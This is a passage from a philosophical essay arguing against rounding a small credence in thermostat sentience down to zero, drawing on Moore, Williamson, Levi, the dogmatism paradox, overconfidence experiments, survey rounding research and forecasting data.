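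Sebo has taken the case against very low starting probabilities furthest, but for beings that are stronger candidates for consciousness than thermostats. In 2023, he and Long reviewed the conditions that philosophers and scientists have proposed for consciousness. They argued that putting the probability of conscious AI systems by 2030 below one in a thousand would require too much confidence that disputed conditions are necessary and that no system will meet them. A thermostat meets almost none of these conditions, whereas future AI systems may meet many, so a sceptic about thermostats can reach a very low number with much less confidence in any one condition. *Everything and nothing is conscious* gives 75% as an example of a starting probability, but that figure is for organisms with nervous systems and complex cognition and is no guide to thermostats.

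Expert disagreement therefore supports a positive credence in thermostat sentience but does little to show how large it should be. It is no argument against a person who claims to know that the dissenters are wrong, because anyone who really knows that thermostats feel nothing may not need to allow for other people's mistakes.

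## Claiming to know that a thermostat is not sentient

If asked whether a thermostat has feelings, most people would say they know it doesn't, rather than give a probability. People know plenty of ordinary things in this way, such as that Paris is in France, and they don't usually assign any credence to its being in Spain. The dogmatist takes the claim about thermostats at face value. If we know that thermostats feel nothing, our credence in their sentience should be 0, and any theory of consciousness that implies they are sentient is false.

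### Searle and McCarthy

John Searle took this attitude in 1980, in the article that introduced his Chinese room thought experiment. In passing, he objected to a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that thermostats have beliefs. Searle admitted that he gave no argument for his objection. In his view, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. If a theory denies this, he thought, that is a counterexample to the theory.

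In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) credits a simple thermostat with only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In McCarthy's account, it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He sees no need to say that it understands the concept of "too cold". He ascribes beliefs to a machine when doing so helps people to understand, predict or repair it. For example, when the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was cold. Both thermostats were working, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

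In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denies that his view ascribes beliefs to all machinery, and he excludes telephones, light switches and calculators, for example. In an earlier paper, he also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a computer's bare hardware. He compares including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need a number system if every set had at most one member, but a general theory has to cover the simple cases too.

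Searle and McCarthy may both have been right, because they meant different things by "belief". Searle meant beliefs of the kind people have, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, while McCarthy meant a useful way of describing a machine's state. Neither was claiming that a thermostat feels anything. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a machine could have a belief without having anything else we associate with minds. Someone could accept everything he wrote about thermostats and still claim to know that they have no experiences.

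The dispute shows how much an obvious fact can depend on an unclear word. "Thermostats feel nothing" seems safer than "thermostats have no beliefs", since hardly anyone uses "pain" as a convenient label for the state of a heating system. So one can apply Searle's argument to feeling instead of belief, and say that a theory on which thermostats feel something has failed for that reason.

This move fits a little awkwardly with the rest of Searle's article. He thought brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and that whether other materials have the same powers is an empirical question. Martians, for example, might have minds even if their brains were made of quite different stuff. Whether a metal strip and a switch have the powers needed for pain would then seem to be an empirical question too. It may be an easy one, but it is hard to be sure of that without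 knowing what those powers are.

### Moore's way of arguing

G. E. Moore, who taught philosophy at Cambridge in the early twentieth century, argued in a similar way about the external world. David Hume's principles seemed to imply that Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore replied that he did know this, and that at least one of the principles must therefore be false. He was more certain about the pencil than about any premise in the argument against it. The version for thermostats is:

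1. We know that thermostats feel nothing.
2. If theory T is true, thermostats feel something.
3. So T is false.

A defender of T can instead follow Moore and argue from the truth of T that the first premise is false. Many philosophers think this reversal succeeds whenever the argument against common sense is purely philosophical. They think science can overturn common sense because it draws on observations, but philosophy can't.

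Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues against this contrast. According to special relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference, and no frame is the right one. A rival, the neo-Lorentzian view, makes exactly the same predictions but adds that one frame is right, which preserves the common-sense idea of simultaneity. No experiment could decide between the two. Most scientists prefer special relativity because it is simpler. But the principle that simpler theories deserve more credence is a philosophical one, so anyone who gives up absolute simultaneity for this reason trusts a philosophical principle more than common sense, and other philosophical premises could be just as strong.

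The same choice arises for thermostats, because any theory on which they feel something has a rival that matches it for humans but excludes simple devices. This exclusion looks as optional as the privileged frame in physics, so a person who rejects the frame needs some reason to accept the exclusion.

Common sense isn't equally secure on every subject. Rinard allows that the belief in absolute simultaneity may have been weaker from the start than the belief that we have hands. A dogmatist could say that the belief that thermostats aren't sentient is as secure as the belief that we have hands. But Moore could see his pencil, and nobody can see that a thermostat lacks feeling. Most people have also never thought about thermostat sentience until a philosopher raised it, which makes the belief more like the one about simultaneity.

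Even where Moore's argument succeeds, it doesn't produce a credence of zero. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that thermostats feel nothing and, before noticing what T implies, is 50% sure of T. These credences are inconsistent, because T can't be more probable than something it implies. Moore would have the person keep the first and lower the second to at most 0.1%. That still leaves a 0.1% credence in thermostat sentience, which is more than enough to make a trillion devices matter. To justify a credence of zero, the dogmatist needs an account on which knowing something makes it certain.

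### Knowledge as evidence

Williamson has such an account. He identifies a person's evidence with everything the person knows. The probability of a hypothesis H on their evidence is then

P(H given K),

where K combines everything they know, and P measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. If K includes the fact that thermostats feel nothing, then K contradicts thermostat sentience, and the probability of thermostat sentience on that evidence is 0. If credences should match the probabilities on one's evidence, the person's credence should also be 0.

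This probability can rise from zero again, because people can lose knowledge. Williamson imagines someone who sees a red ball and a black ball go into an empty bag, then draws one ball at a time and puts it back. After thousands of draws, all red, this person should start to doubt that there was ever a black ball. Conditionalization could not produce this doubt, because the probability that the bag held a black ball began at 1. On Williamson's account, the run of red draws destroys the person's knowledge that a black ball went into the bag, and they should now use the probabilities given what they still know.

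Suppose P gives thermostat sentience a probability of 10^-6 given everything a person knows except that thermostats feel nothing. As long as the person knows that too, their credence should be 0. Now suppose an experiment produces a result that is 10,000 times more likely if simple devices are sentient than if they are not, and because of it the person no longer knows that thermostats feel nothing. Their credence should then be about 1%, the same as if it had been 10^-6 before the experiment. This answers Earman's worry that people who abandon a credence of zero have no basis for deciding what to believe next.

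This works only because P initially gave thermostat sentience a positive value. A defender of regularity could fairly say that the principle survives as a rule about P, and that the dogmatist has merely set that value aside for as long as the knowledge lasts. But during that time the trillion devices get no weight, which is the result the dogmatist wanted.

A more serious limitation is that the account can't help people find out whether they know that thermostats aren't sentient. If thermostats are sentient, nobody knows that they aren't, and anyone with credence zero is making a mistake, however certain they feel. Williamson also denies that people who know something can always know that they know it. One person might be entitled to credence zero while another, who feels just as sure for reasons that seem just as good, is not.

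### Certain but open to correction

On Isaac Levi's account, a hypothesis is seriously possible for a person if it is consistent with everything that person fully believes, whether or not those beliefs are true. Only serious possibilities receive positive credence. Someone who fully believes that thermostats feel nothing therefore rules out their sentience as a serious possibility and gives it zero credence.

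Levi thought that critics of such certainty confuse it with being unable to change one's mind. A person who is certain sees no serious possibility of being wrong now, but can still recognise that they might have good reason to think differently next year. The charge of stubbornness applies to people who only ever conditionalize, because conditionalizing never raises a credence of zero. Levi also allowed contraction, in which a person stops taking some claim for granted. The claim's denial becomes a serious possibility again, and the person assigns it a credence using a standing rule about which credences suit which body of beliefs.

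Contraction requires a good reason. A person may find that their beliefs conflict, for instance because a trusted instrument gives a reading they were certain it could never give. They must then give up a belief, though it might be their trust in the instrument. Or they may meet a theory that explains a great deal but contradicts something they believe, and suspend that belief to give the theory a fair hearing. This may seem odd if they are certain the theory is false, but Levi replied that suspending a belief can't introduce an error, since it gives up some information and adds no new beliefs.

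This is a good answer to the charge of stubbornness, but it allows the expected weight of thermostats to jump suddenly from nothing to a large amount. An engineer might be certain on Monday that thermostats feel nothing, then read a paper on Tuesday that persuades them to suspend the belief and adopt a credence of 10^-4. The expected weight of the trillion devices would then rise from 0 to 100,000 humans. An engineer who began at 10^-6 would already have given the devices an expected weight of 1,000 humans, and so would have had some warning of the problem.

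Dogmatists who plan to change their minds if an experiment succeeds can also be led into the three bets that guarantee a loss. They can answer that they expect a successful experiment to mislead them. Similarly, a 10% chance that somebody will slip me a drug that makes me 50% confident I can fly doesn't mean I should be 5% confident of it now. But nobody thinks the drugged opinion would be reasonable, whereas Levi's point was that the dogmatist's change of mind would be. Dogmatists who give this answer therefore have to call their future opinion both reasonable and certainly mistaken, which is uncomfortable.

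Some Bayesians would not count contraction as a rational response to evidence. Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, defends the view that the only rational response is to conditionalize on one's total evidence. That view is about ideal agents, who never make mistakes, and Dormandy offers no guidelines for the rest of us. A person who has wrongly become certain about thermostats needs guidelines, and Levi's account provides some.

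### Ignoring evidence against what one knows

Saul Kripke devised a puzzle, which Gilbert Harman put into print in 1973, that seems to show that anyone who knows anything may stop listening. Philosophers call it the dogmatism paradox. For thermostats it goes:

1. A person knows that thermostats feel nothing.
2. If thermostats feel nothing, any evidence that they feel something is misleading.
3. So the person knows that any such evidence is misleading.
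4. People may ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the person may ignore any evidence that thermostats feel something.

The same reasoning would permit someone who knows where they parked to ignore the empty space where the car used to be.

Harman answers that new evidence can change what one knows. Suppose neurologists discover that a small loop of neurons is active whenever patients are in pain. When they silence the loop the pain stops, and when they replace it with a simple electronic loop the pain comes back. Millions of thermostats turn out to contain the same electronic loop. Before the discovery, a person might have known that thermostats feel nothing, and therefore that any evidence to the contrary was misleading. Once they learn of the discovery, they may no longer know that thermostats feel nothing. If so, they also no longer know that evidence to the contrary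 is misleading, and can't dismiss the discovery on that ground.

They might still have a good reply to the discovery. A car needs spark plugs to run, but a spark plug doesn't run on its own. Likewise, a loop that a brain needs for pain may feel nothing on its own. If so, the person keeps their knowledge because they have explained the evidence rather than ignored it.

Harman's answer does not cover the decision whether to seek evidence in the first place. Suppose a research council asks the dogmatist, whose credence in thermostat sentience is zero, whether to fund a study of electronic loops. In the dogmatist's view, the part of the study that deals with thermostats can only confirm what they already know or mislead them into giving it up. They have no reason to pay for that part, and may even have a reason to prevent it. Kripke worried about this kind of case, in which someone decides in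 advance to avoid evidence against what they know. A person with a credence of 10^-6 would see some value in the study, and with a trillion devices at stake the value might be considerable. So people whose certainty is open to correction in principle may rarely encounter evidence that would correct it, if they decide which questions to investigate.

### How often people are wrong when they are certain

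People may feel sure that thermostats feel nothing without knowing it. In one of a series of experiments published in 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them give the probability that each answer was correct. Only about 70% to 85% of the answers given a probability of 100% were right.

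Since many people find probabilities awkward, the psychologists also tried odds. They asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. Confidence matched accuracy quite well up to odds of about 3 to 1. At 100 to 1, where people should have been wrong about 1% of the time, they were wrong 27% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were still wrong 10% to 15% of the time.

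People also meant the high odds they gave. They remained overconfident even after a lecture on odds. In a version with real bets, 13 of 19 people agreed to stake money on answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. They got 12% of those answers wrong, and all 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

Error rates vary a great deal with the kind of question, so a 10% error rate on other questions is no reason to conclude that thermostats have a 10% chance of being sentient. People aren't wrong 10% of the time about whether they have hands, for example. According to a theory by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, overconfidence appears in some conditions, disappears in others and can turn into underconfidence. People answer hard questions by relying on cues that usually work, such as guessing that the city they have heard of is the bigger one. Quiz writers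 favor questions on which the obvious cue gives the wrong answer, so a quiz can make people look worse at judging their own knowledge than they are in daily life.

The thermostat is probably not a fair question by this standard. The obvious cues that it isn't sentient are that it doesn't move around, cry out or do anything that its wiring fails to explain. These cues work well for telling a sleeping cat from a cushion, but philosophers chose the thermostat because it is an extreme case, far from those on which anyone learned to use the cues. People also can't learn from their mistakes here, because nobody has ever found out whether they were right about a thermostat. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who show little or no overconfidence, find out very quickly whether they were right.

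We therefore learn little from the experiments about how likely thermostats are to be sentient. But the experiments weaken one argument a dogmatist might offer, that we must know thermostats aren't sentient because we are so sure of it. People willing to give odds of a million to one were about as sure as anyone gets.

### Animals, babies and insects

People's record of judging which beings are sentient is more relevant here than their answers to a quiz about causes of death, and that record is poor. Sebo notes that many Western philosophers and scientists once believed that only humans are sentient, some because they thought consciousness requires a soul and others because they thought it requires advanced language and reason. Later, many philosophers who accepted that other vertebrates could be sentient still thought that invertebrates couldn't. Sebo adds that every generation has made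 serious moral mistakes, and that leaving out beings who matter has been more common than including beings who don't. As late as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that babies could feel pain as adults do.

Many of these people would have claimed to know that they were right. They could have reasoned as Moore did and dismissed a theory of animal pain because it conflicted with something they thought they knew. Williamson's account correctly implies that they would have been wrong to do so, because they didn't know it, but this would not have helped them or the animals much at the time.

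This record probably bears less on thermostats than on other candidates. Dogs yelp, babies scream, and both have nervous systems much like ours, so the people who denied their pain had to explain away a lot of evidence. With very simple things, people have often made the opposite mistake, crediting rivers, storms and volcanoes with moods and intentions that hardly anyone now thinks they have. Someone who is certain that thermostats are not sentient can say they have learned from both kinds of mistake.

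Insects are a harder test for dogmatism than thermostats, since people who say they know a thermostat feels nothing have often said the same of a fly. Searle thought that apes and dogs have minds because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because their bodies are made of the same sort of stuff as ours. The second reason applies fairly well to a fly, and the first perhaps applies to some extent, but neither applies to a thermostat. So a dogmatist can consistently claim to know that thermostats feel nothing while admitting that they don't know whether flies do.

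But consistency depends on the person's reason for claiming to know. If their reason is that a thermostat is "just a mechanism", they will be tempted to say the same of a fly once somebody maps its nervous system in enough detail. If their reason is that a thermostat has no nervous system, the argument doesn't apply to flies, but it relies on a view about what sentience requires that some theories of consciousness reject. A mistake about insects would be serious, because somebody who wrongly claimed to know that insects feel nothing would ignore the enormous expected weight of those now alive.

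### The atheist and the wager

Atheists have long had the same option in reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. If p is a person's credence that God exists, the expected value of believing is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞

for any positive real number p. The size of p makes no difference, so a one-in-a-trillion credence in God is as good for Pascal's purposes as a credence of one half. At p = 0, the infinite reward drops out.

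Hájek points out that Pascal's wager depends on the premise that rationality requires a positive credence in God's existence, and that a strict atheist can reject this premise. Some atheists think reason alone can show that God does not exist, for instance because the idea of an all-powerful and perfectly good being contains a contradiction. Others could say that rationality requires only that a person's credences fit together, and a credence of 0 that God exists fits with a credence of 1 that God does not.

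The second defence seems too generous. If rationality demands only consistency, one person can rationally have credence zero that thermostats are sentient, but another can rationally have credence zero that dogs are sentient, and a third can rationally be certain that thermostats are in agony. A dogmatist who claims to *know* that thermostats are not sentient wants to say more for this opinion than that it is consistent. The first defence would support that stronger claim, but only if the argument about the concept of sentience is good enough to make someone certain.

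Thermostats also differ from God in that the stakes are finite. The atheist needs a credence of zero, because any positive real credence multiplied by Pascal's infinite reward is still infinite. At a credence of 10^-30, the trillion devices have an expected weight of only 10^-21 humans, which is negligible. The dogmatist about thermostats is therefore claiming more than is needed to dismiss the trillion devices. Claiming knowledge is appealing because it seems to spare the dogmatist from defending a figure like 10^-30 against people who think it should be 10^-7.

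Suppose an atheist has a credence of 1% in God on Monday, hears Pascal's wager on Tuesday, and then announces a credence of zero. The change is suspicious because the atheist has no new evidence about God and has learned only that the old credence had unwelcome practical implications. The same suspicion applies to anyone who claims to know that thermostats are not sentient only after seeing what a small credence implies when there are a trillion of them. One check is to ask whether they would have claimed the same certainty if there were only one thermostat in the world. Many people would have, which counts in the dogmatist's favour.

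### Knowledge that does not depend on a theory

Critics sometimes argue that we can't know a hypothesis is false if well-informed people take it seriously and we can't rule it out. Chalmers takes seriously the idea that thermostats are conscious, so on this argument the rest of us don't know that they aren't. But some philosophers and scientists believe that nothing is really coloured, and it would be strange if their view prevented everyone else from knowing that tomatoes are red. We could then know about black holes, which physicists agree on, but not about the colour of tomatoes. The dogmatist can therefore reasonably deny that informed dissent always prevents knowledge.

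The dogmatist still has to say where the knowledge comes from. It doesn't come from watching thermostats, because they would behave the same way whether or not they felt anything. If thermostats had feelings, everyone would still think that they had none, whereas I would soon stop believing that I had two hands if I lost one. Some philosophers deny that a belief that we would hold even if it were false can be knowledge. Others think that this requirement is too strict, because it implies that people don't know that they aren't brains in vats.

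A more forgiving test is whether the belief could easily have been wrong. But if thermostats couldn't possibly have feelings, even a lucky guess that they have none would pass. It seems better to ask whether the same way of forming beliefs could easily have led to a mistake about something else. The history of beliefs about animals and babies suggests that a person who thinks "it's so unlike me that it can't feel anything" could easily make such a mistake.

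If pressed, most dogmatists would probably give a better reason. They would say that feelings need a brain, a living body, or at least much more complexity than a thermostat has. Any of these may be true, and anyone who accepts one has a good reason for a low credence in thermostat sentience. But each is a claim about what consciousness requires, and integrated information theory and panpsychism deny all of them. A person can't know that thermostats feel nothing because feelings need a brain, and then use that knowledge to prove the panpsychist wrong. If there is a 0.1% chance that the panpsychist is right about what feelings need, there is the same chance that the person's reason is false.

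The dogmatist therefore needs knowledge that doesn't depend on any disputed theory of consciousness. Moore's knowledge of his pencil is independent of theory in this way, since he could see the pencil whatever he thought of Hume. Wittgenstein's view that it makes no sense to speak of such things as having feelings might also have helped the dogmatist, but it is itself disputed. Someone who says that a thermostat is only a switch and a strip of metal describes its parts correctly, but still has to explain how they know that those parts aren't enough for sentience.

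## Rounding a small credence to zero, or leaving it vague

People who can't explain how they know that thermostats feel nothing could instead admit that their credence in thermostat sentience is slightly above zero, but say it is so small that they may as well round it down. People often do this with other quantities. A cook measuring rice ignores a stray grain, and most of us would describe a one-in-a-million chance of rain as no chance.

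### What rounding could mean

A person who rounds a credence of 10^-6 to 0 might be doing any of three things. They might report 0 while their credence remains 10^-6. They might use 0 in a calculation to save effort, expecting about the same answer. Or their credence might itself become 0.

Reporting a credence of 0.000001 as zero is like formatting a spreadsheet cell to show two decimal places. The cell displays 0.00, but any formula that refers to it still uses 0.000001. Calculating with zero is like typing 0 into one formula and leaving the cell alone. Coming to have credence zero is like typing 0 into the cell itself, which erases the old value.

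Regularity is about the credences people have, not what they say or which figures they use for convenience, so only coming to have credence zero conflicts with it. Speaking as if the credence were zero, or using zero as a convenient figure, can still cause trouble. In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo warns that wide audiences miss nuances, so a person who says that some being is probably not conscious may seem to deny that it deserves any consideration. He is more sympathetic to rough figures in practical reasoning, because people apply simple rules more reliably than complicated ones. His example gives all mammals a 90% chance of consciousness, all birds 80% and other vertebrates 70%. None of these figures is zero, so none removes a being from the calculation.

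The case for coming to have credence zero starts from how little people can tell about their own tiny credences:

1. A person who reflects on thermostats cannot tell whether their credence in thermostat sentience is 10^-7 or 10^-9.
2. If a person cannot tell two credences apart, the difference between them carries no information about the person's opinion.
3. So the person should drop the meaningless digits and adopt the simplest number nearby, which is 0.

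The first premise is plausible for thermostats, though it isn't true of all small probabilities. Anyone can tell that a ticket in a lottery of ten million has a better chance than a ticket in a lottery of a billion, because we can count the tickets. The closest equivalent for thermostats is a sum over theories of consciousness, and the figures in that sum are guesses.

### How people report small chances

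In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, the economists Manski and Molinari (2010) examined the 2006 round of the Health and Retirement Study, in which thousands of Americans over 50 gave the percentage chance of various events, such as losing their job. Most answers were multiples of five or ten, and some people rounded much more than others. Manski and Molinari therefore proposed estimating how coarsely each person rounds from their whole pattern of answers, and treating each answer as a range. For example, if someone only ever gives multiples of five, an answer of 0 might mean anything from 0 to 2.5%.

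The survey told people to answer 0 if they thought there was "absolutely no chance" of the event. Ying's (2017) thesis reproduced the figures for individual questions. Of the 4,797 people asked about losing their job in the next year, 46% answered 0 and fewer than 3% answered between 1 and 4. About 65% answered 0 for the chance of receiving $5,000 or more from other people over the next ten years. Many of these zeros were probably small positive numbers rounded down, since it is hard to believe that so many people had ruled these events out completely.

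In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended the analysis to seven rounds of the survey between 2002 and 2014, with an average of about 107 answers per person. About half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. This suggests that people care more about the difference between 1% and 5% than about the difference between 51% and 55%. But even a person who rounds only to the nearest whole percent would report any credence below 0.5% as 0. Someone who honestly answers 0 could therefore have a credence in thermostat sentience just under 0.5%, which would give the trillion devices in the earlier example an expected weight of about five million humans.

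Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to keep their answers simple or to convey that they have only partial knowledge. A person who wants a simple answer has a definite credence and reports it roughly, whereas a person with partial knowledge may have no definite credence to report. Because the answers look the same, Manski and Molinari recommended that surveys ask people why they round. Among professionals, rounding may have little to do with uncertainty. In *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, Clements (2021) found that economic forecasters often round their probabilities of a decline, but found little evidence that they round their inflation and unemployment forecasts more when they are less certain.

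Giustinelli and colleagues also mention a conjecture by the economists Lee Lillard and Robert Willis that people consider a range of probabilities for an event and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100% is closest to the one they think most likely. For example, someone might be 90% confident that the right probability of thermostat sentience is practically zero and 10% confident that it is 10^-5. They would answer 0, but the average is 10^-6, and expected weight depends on the average.

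### What rounding costs in accuracy

If the digits in people's probabilities carried no information, removing them would not make forecasts worse. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts of world politics from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. A total of 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

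Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The table gives the average increase in the score after rounding, for all the forecasters and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year.

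| Number of bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 2% | 40% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Still, rounding clearly discarded information they had. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss with seven bins could have been due to chance, but the median loss of about 1% was statistically significant.

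This experiment did not round any forecasts to zero. With seven bins, the lowest ran from 0 to about 14%, so a forecast of 1% became about 7%. The superforecasters' Brier scores in the lowest and highest bins got 86% worse on average, which suggests they had good reason to go as low as they did. Moving away from the extremes did not clearly hurt the other forecasters' scores. On a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, forecasters as a group did slightly better in those bins after rounding. That fits the earlier experiments on extreme confidence and suggests people who feel almost certain should often move away from zero instead of towards it.

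How much harm rounding to zero does depends on the method of scoring. If an event has probability p and a person forecasts q, their expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

so rounding adds (p − q)² to the expected error. Rounding 10^-6 to 0 adds only 10^-12, and nobody would ever notice. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what actually happened. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single wrong zero outweighs any number of good forecasts. Friedman and colleagues had to deal with this, since 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%. To use the logarithmic score at all, they first changed these to 1% and 99%.

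We can't use the survey research or the tournament to decide how to treat a small credence in thermostat sentience. The survey shows how people report their credences, not whether those credences are justified. The tournament compared forecasts with outcomes, but its organisers chose questions that judges could settle during the study, and forecasters typically made their predictions a couple of months before a question closed. Judges may never be able to settle whether thermostats feel anything, so we can't check whether a credence of 10^-6 would be more accurate than a credence of 0.

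Even if every question had an answer, the tournament would be much too small to assess numbers like these. If all 888,328 forecasts had concerned separate events, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, we would expect fewer than one to happen. People who gave each event a probability of 10^-6, 10^-7 or 0 would probably have ended up with almost the same record.

### From vague digits to zero

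These results don't undermine the first premise of the argument for zero, since nothing suggests that people can tell 10^-7 from 10^-9 by reflection. But the conclusion doesn't follow. A person probably can't tell 10^-7 from 10^-5 by reflection either, so the argument gives them just as much reason to round their credence up to 10^-5. Zero is also a precise value, so someone who isn't entitled to the precision of 0.0000001 isn't obviously entitled to the precision of zero.

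A credence of zero is harder to justify than a credence of 10^-6. A credence of 10^-6 puts the odds against thermostat sentience at about a million to one, and someone may well struggle to defend that figure against a critic who prefers a hundred thousand to one. A credence of zero implies that the odds against it are greater than any finite figure, which is even harder to defend to that critic. Similarly, if I don't know how many bacteria are on a door handle, I can't justify saying there are 40,000, but that doesn't justify saying there are none.

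A defender of rounding could say that credences describe how a person reasons and acts, rather than being numbers stored in the mind, and that we should choose the simplest description that fits. If a person never thinks about thermostat sentience and never does anything because of it, a credence of 0 seems to describe them as well as a credence of 10^-6 does, and more simply.

This is a better argument, but the two descriptions don't fit the same people. Strong enough evidence could convince someone with a credence of 10^-6, and it would probably also convince many people who say they have no credence in thermostat sentience. If so, a small positive number describes these people better than zero does. Someone whom no such evidence would move may well have a credence of zero already, so they have no small credence to round.

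### A trillion small errors

Rounding 10^-6 to 0 barely changes the credence, but the error in the expected weight grows with the number of devices. In the example of a trillion devices, the error is 1,000 humans, which is the devices' entire expected weight. With a thousand devices, the error would be a millionth of a human, and hardly anyone would object.

Someone who uses zero only for calculation can sensibly decide how large an error they will tolerate and check whether rounding stays within it. To keep the error below one human with a trillion devices, they should round only credences below 10^-9. With a thousand times as many devices, the limit falls to 10^-12. Engineers similarly use 3.14 for pi when designing a bicycle wheel and a more exact value when steering a spacecraft.

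It makes no sense to round credences by the engineer's method, which allows rounding whenever the resulting error is tolerable. Whether the error is tolerable depends on how many thermostats there are, but building more thermostats gives nobody any evidence about whether thermostats feel anything. A person who used this method would have credence 0 in thermostat sentience when there were a thousand thermostats and credence 10^-6 when there were a trillion, without having learned anything about what thermostats are like. A fixed limit would avoid this, but for any fixed limit, some number of devices would make the error intolerable. If the person would ignore so small a chance however many devices there were, they are discounting it, which they could do without changing their credence.

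### Adding up and dividing

Small credences in different claims can also add up. Take a factory with 1,000 parts that fail independently, each with a chance of 10^-5 of failing this year. The chance that at least one part fails is

1 − (1 − 10^-5)^1000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. A manager who rounds 10^-5 to 0 for each part and then works out the chance that something fails will get 0, because if each of a finite number of claims has probability zero, so does the claim that at least one of them is true. The manager has rounded away a risk that anybody running a factory ought to take seriously.

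If the manager keeps the 1% for the factory as a whole but 0 for each part, they would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. They would pay 99 cents for a bet that pays $100 if any part fails, and sell 1,000 bets, one on each part, that each pay $100 if that part fails, for a twentieth of a cent each. They spend 99 cents and take in 50, so they lose 49 cents if no part fails. If one part fails, the $100 they receive cancels the $100 they owe, and they still lose 49 cents. If several fail, they lose much more. Easwaran's reply to the betting argument for regularity doesn't help here, because the manager sells each bet for more than zero.

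This objection is weaker for thermostats of the same design, since presumably all of them are sentient or none are. Someone who rounds a credence of 10^-6 to zero for each of a trillion such thermostats then ignores only a one-in-a-million chance that any of them is sentient. If the chances were independent, it would be practically certain that some of them were sentient.

Sentience is less closely correlated across different kinds of device. Suppose a person has a credence of 10^-5 in the sentience of each of 1,000 kinds of simple device, including thermostats, smoke detectors and pocket calculators. If the sentience of every kind depends on the same theory being true, the chance that at least one kind is sentient may be little more than 10^-5. If each kind depends on a different theory, and only one of those theories can be true, the chance is 1%. The right figure is probably closer to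 10^-5, since most views on which a smoke detector is sentient imply that a thermostat is too.

However, dependence doesn't change the expected weight, because expected values add up whether or not the claims are independent. If a trillion devices each had an independent 10^-6 chance of being sentient, about a million would be sentient. If the devices are either all sentient or all not, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion sentient ones, which is also a million on average. The expected weight is 1,000 humans in both cases, and rounding the credence to zero reduces it to zero.

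Rounding also gives different results depending on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. The sum over theories in the earlier table was slightly more than two in a million, nearly all of it from two lines of one in a million each. With the same evidence, a person who rounds any credence below 1.5 in a million to 0 gets a total of 0 if they round each line before adding, but slightly more than two in a million if they add first.

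Rounding every small credence to zero would allow a person to round away any claim. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is 10^-7 and rounds to 0, yet one ticket is certain to win. Any claim can be divided into similarly improbable parts, for instance by combining it with each possible winning number. A rule for rounding therefore has to specify which claims it applies to. The natural choice is the question a person cares about, but they might care about thermostats, simple devices or everything without a brain. Their credence that thermostats are sentient could fall below the rounding threshold, while their credence that at least one member of a larger group is sentient falls above it.

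### Losing the original number

A person can consistently have credence zero in thermostat sentience by setting their credence in every possibility where thermostats are sentient to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1. The remaining credences grow by about one part in a million. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditionalization as this same procedure, so the person is updating as if they had learned that thermostats feel nothing, which they haven't. They end up with the same credences as a dogmatist who claims to know that thermostats feel nothing, though they don't claim to know it themselves.

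Rounding of this kind can produce strange certainties elsewhere. The person in the earlier table had a little credence in the view that experience accompanies all information, and thought there was a small chance that, if so, a thermostat's experiences feel good or bad. Rounding sets only their credence in the combination to zero. Their credence in the view barely changes, but they are now certain that if it is true, thermostats' experiences are neutral. If scientists later confirmed the view, this person would have credence 1 that a thermostat never feels anything pleasant or unpleasant, without having learned anything about whether it does.

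Rounding a small credence to 0 also prevents a person from learning from later evidence. Suppose one person rounds to 0 from 10^-7 and another from 10^-9, and they then find evidence that is ten million times likelier if thermostats are sentient than if they are not. Without rounding, the first person's credence would rise to about 50% and the second's to about 1%, so a difference that neither could detect by reflection might matter a great deal later. After rounding, both credences stay at 0.

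Rounding also makes the final credence depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 2 × 10^-4 and rounds anything below 10^-4 to 0. One experiment divides the odds of thermostat sentience by ten, and another multiplies them by a thousand. If the favourable result comes first, the credence rises to about 17% and then falls to about 2%. If the unfavourable result comes first, the credence falls to 2 × 10^-5, is rounded to 0, and stays there. Conditionalization without rounding gives about 2% in either order.

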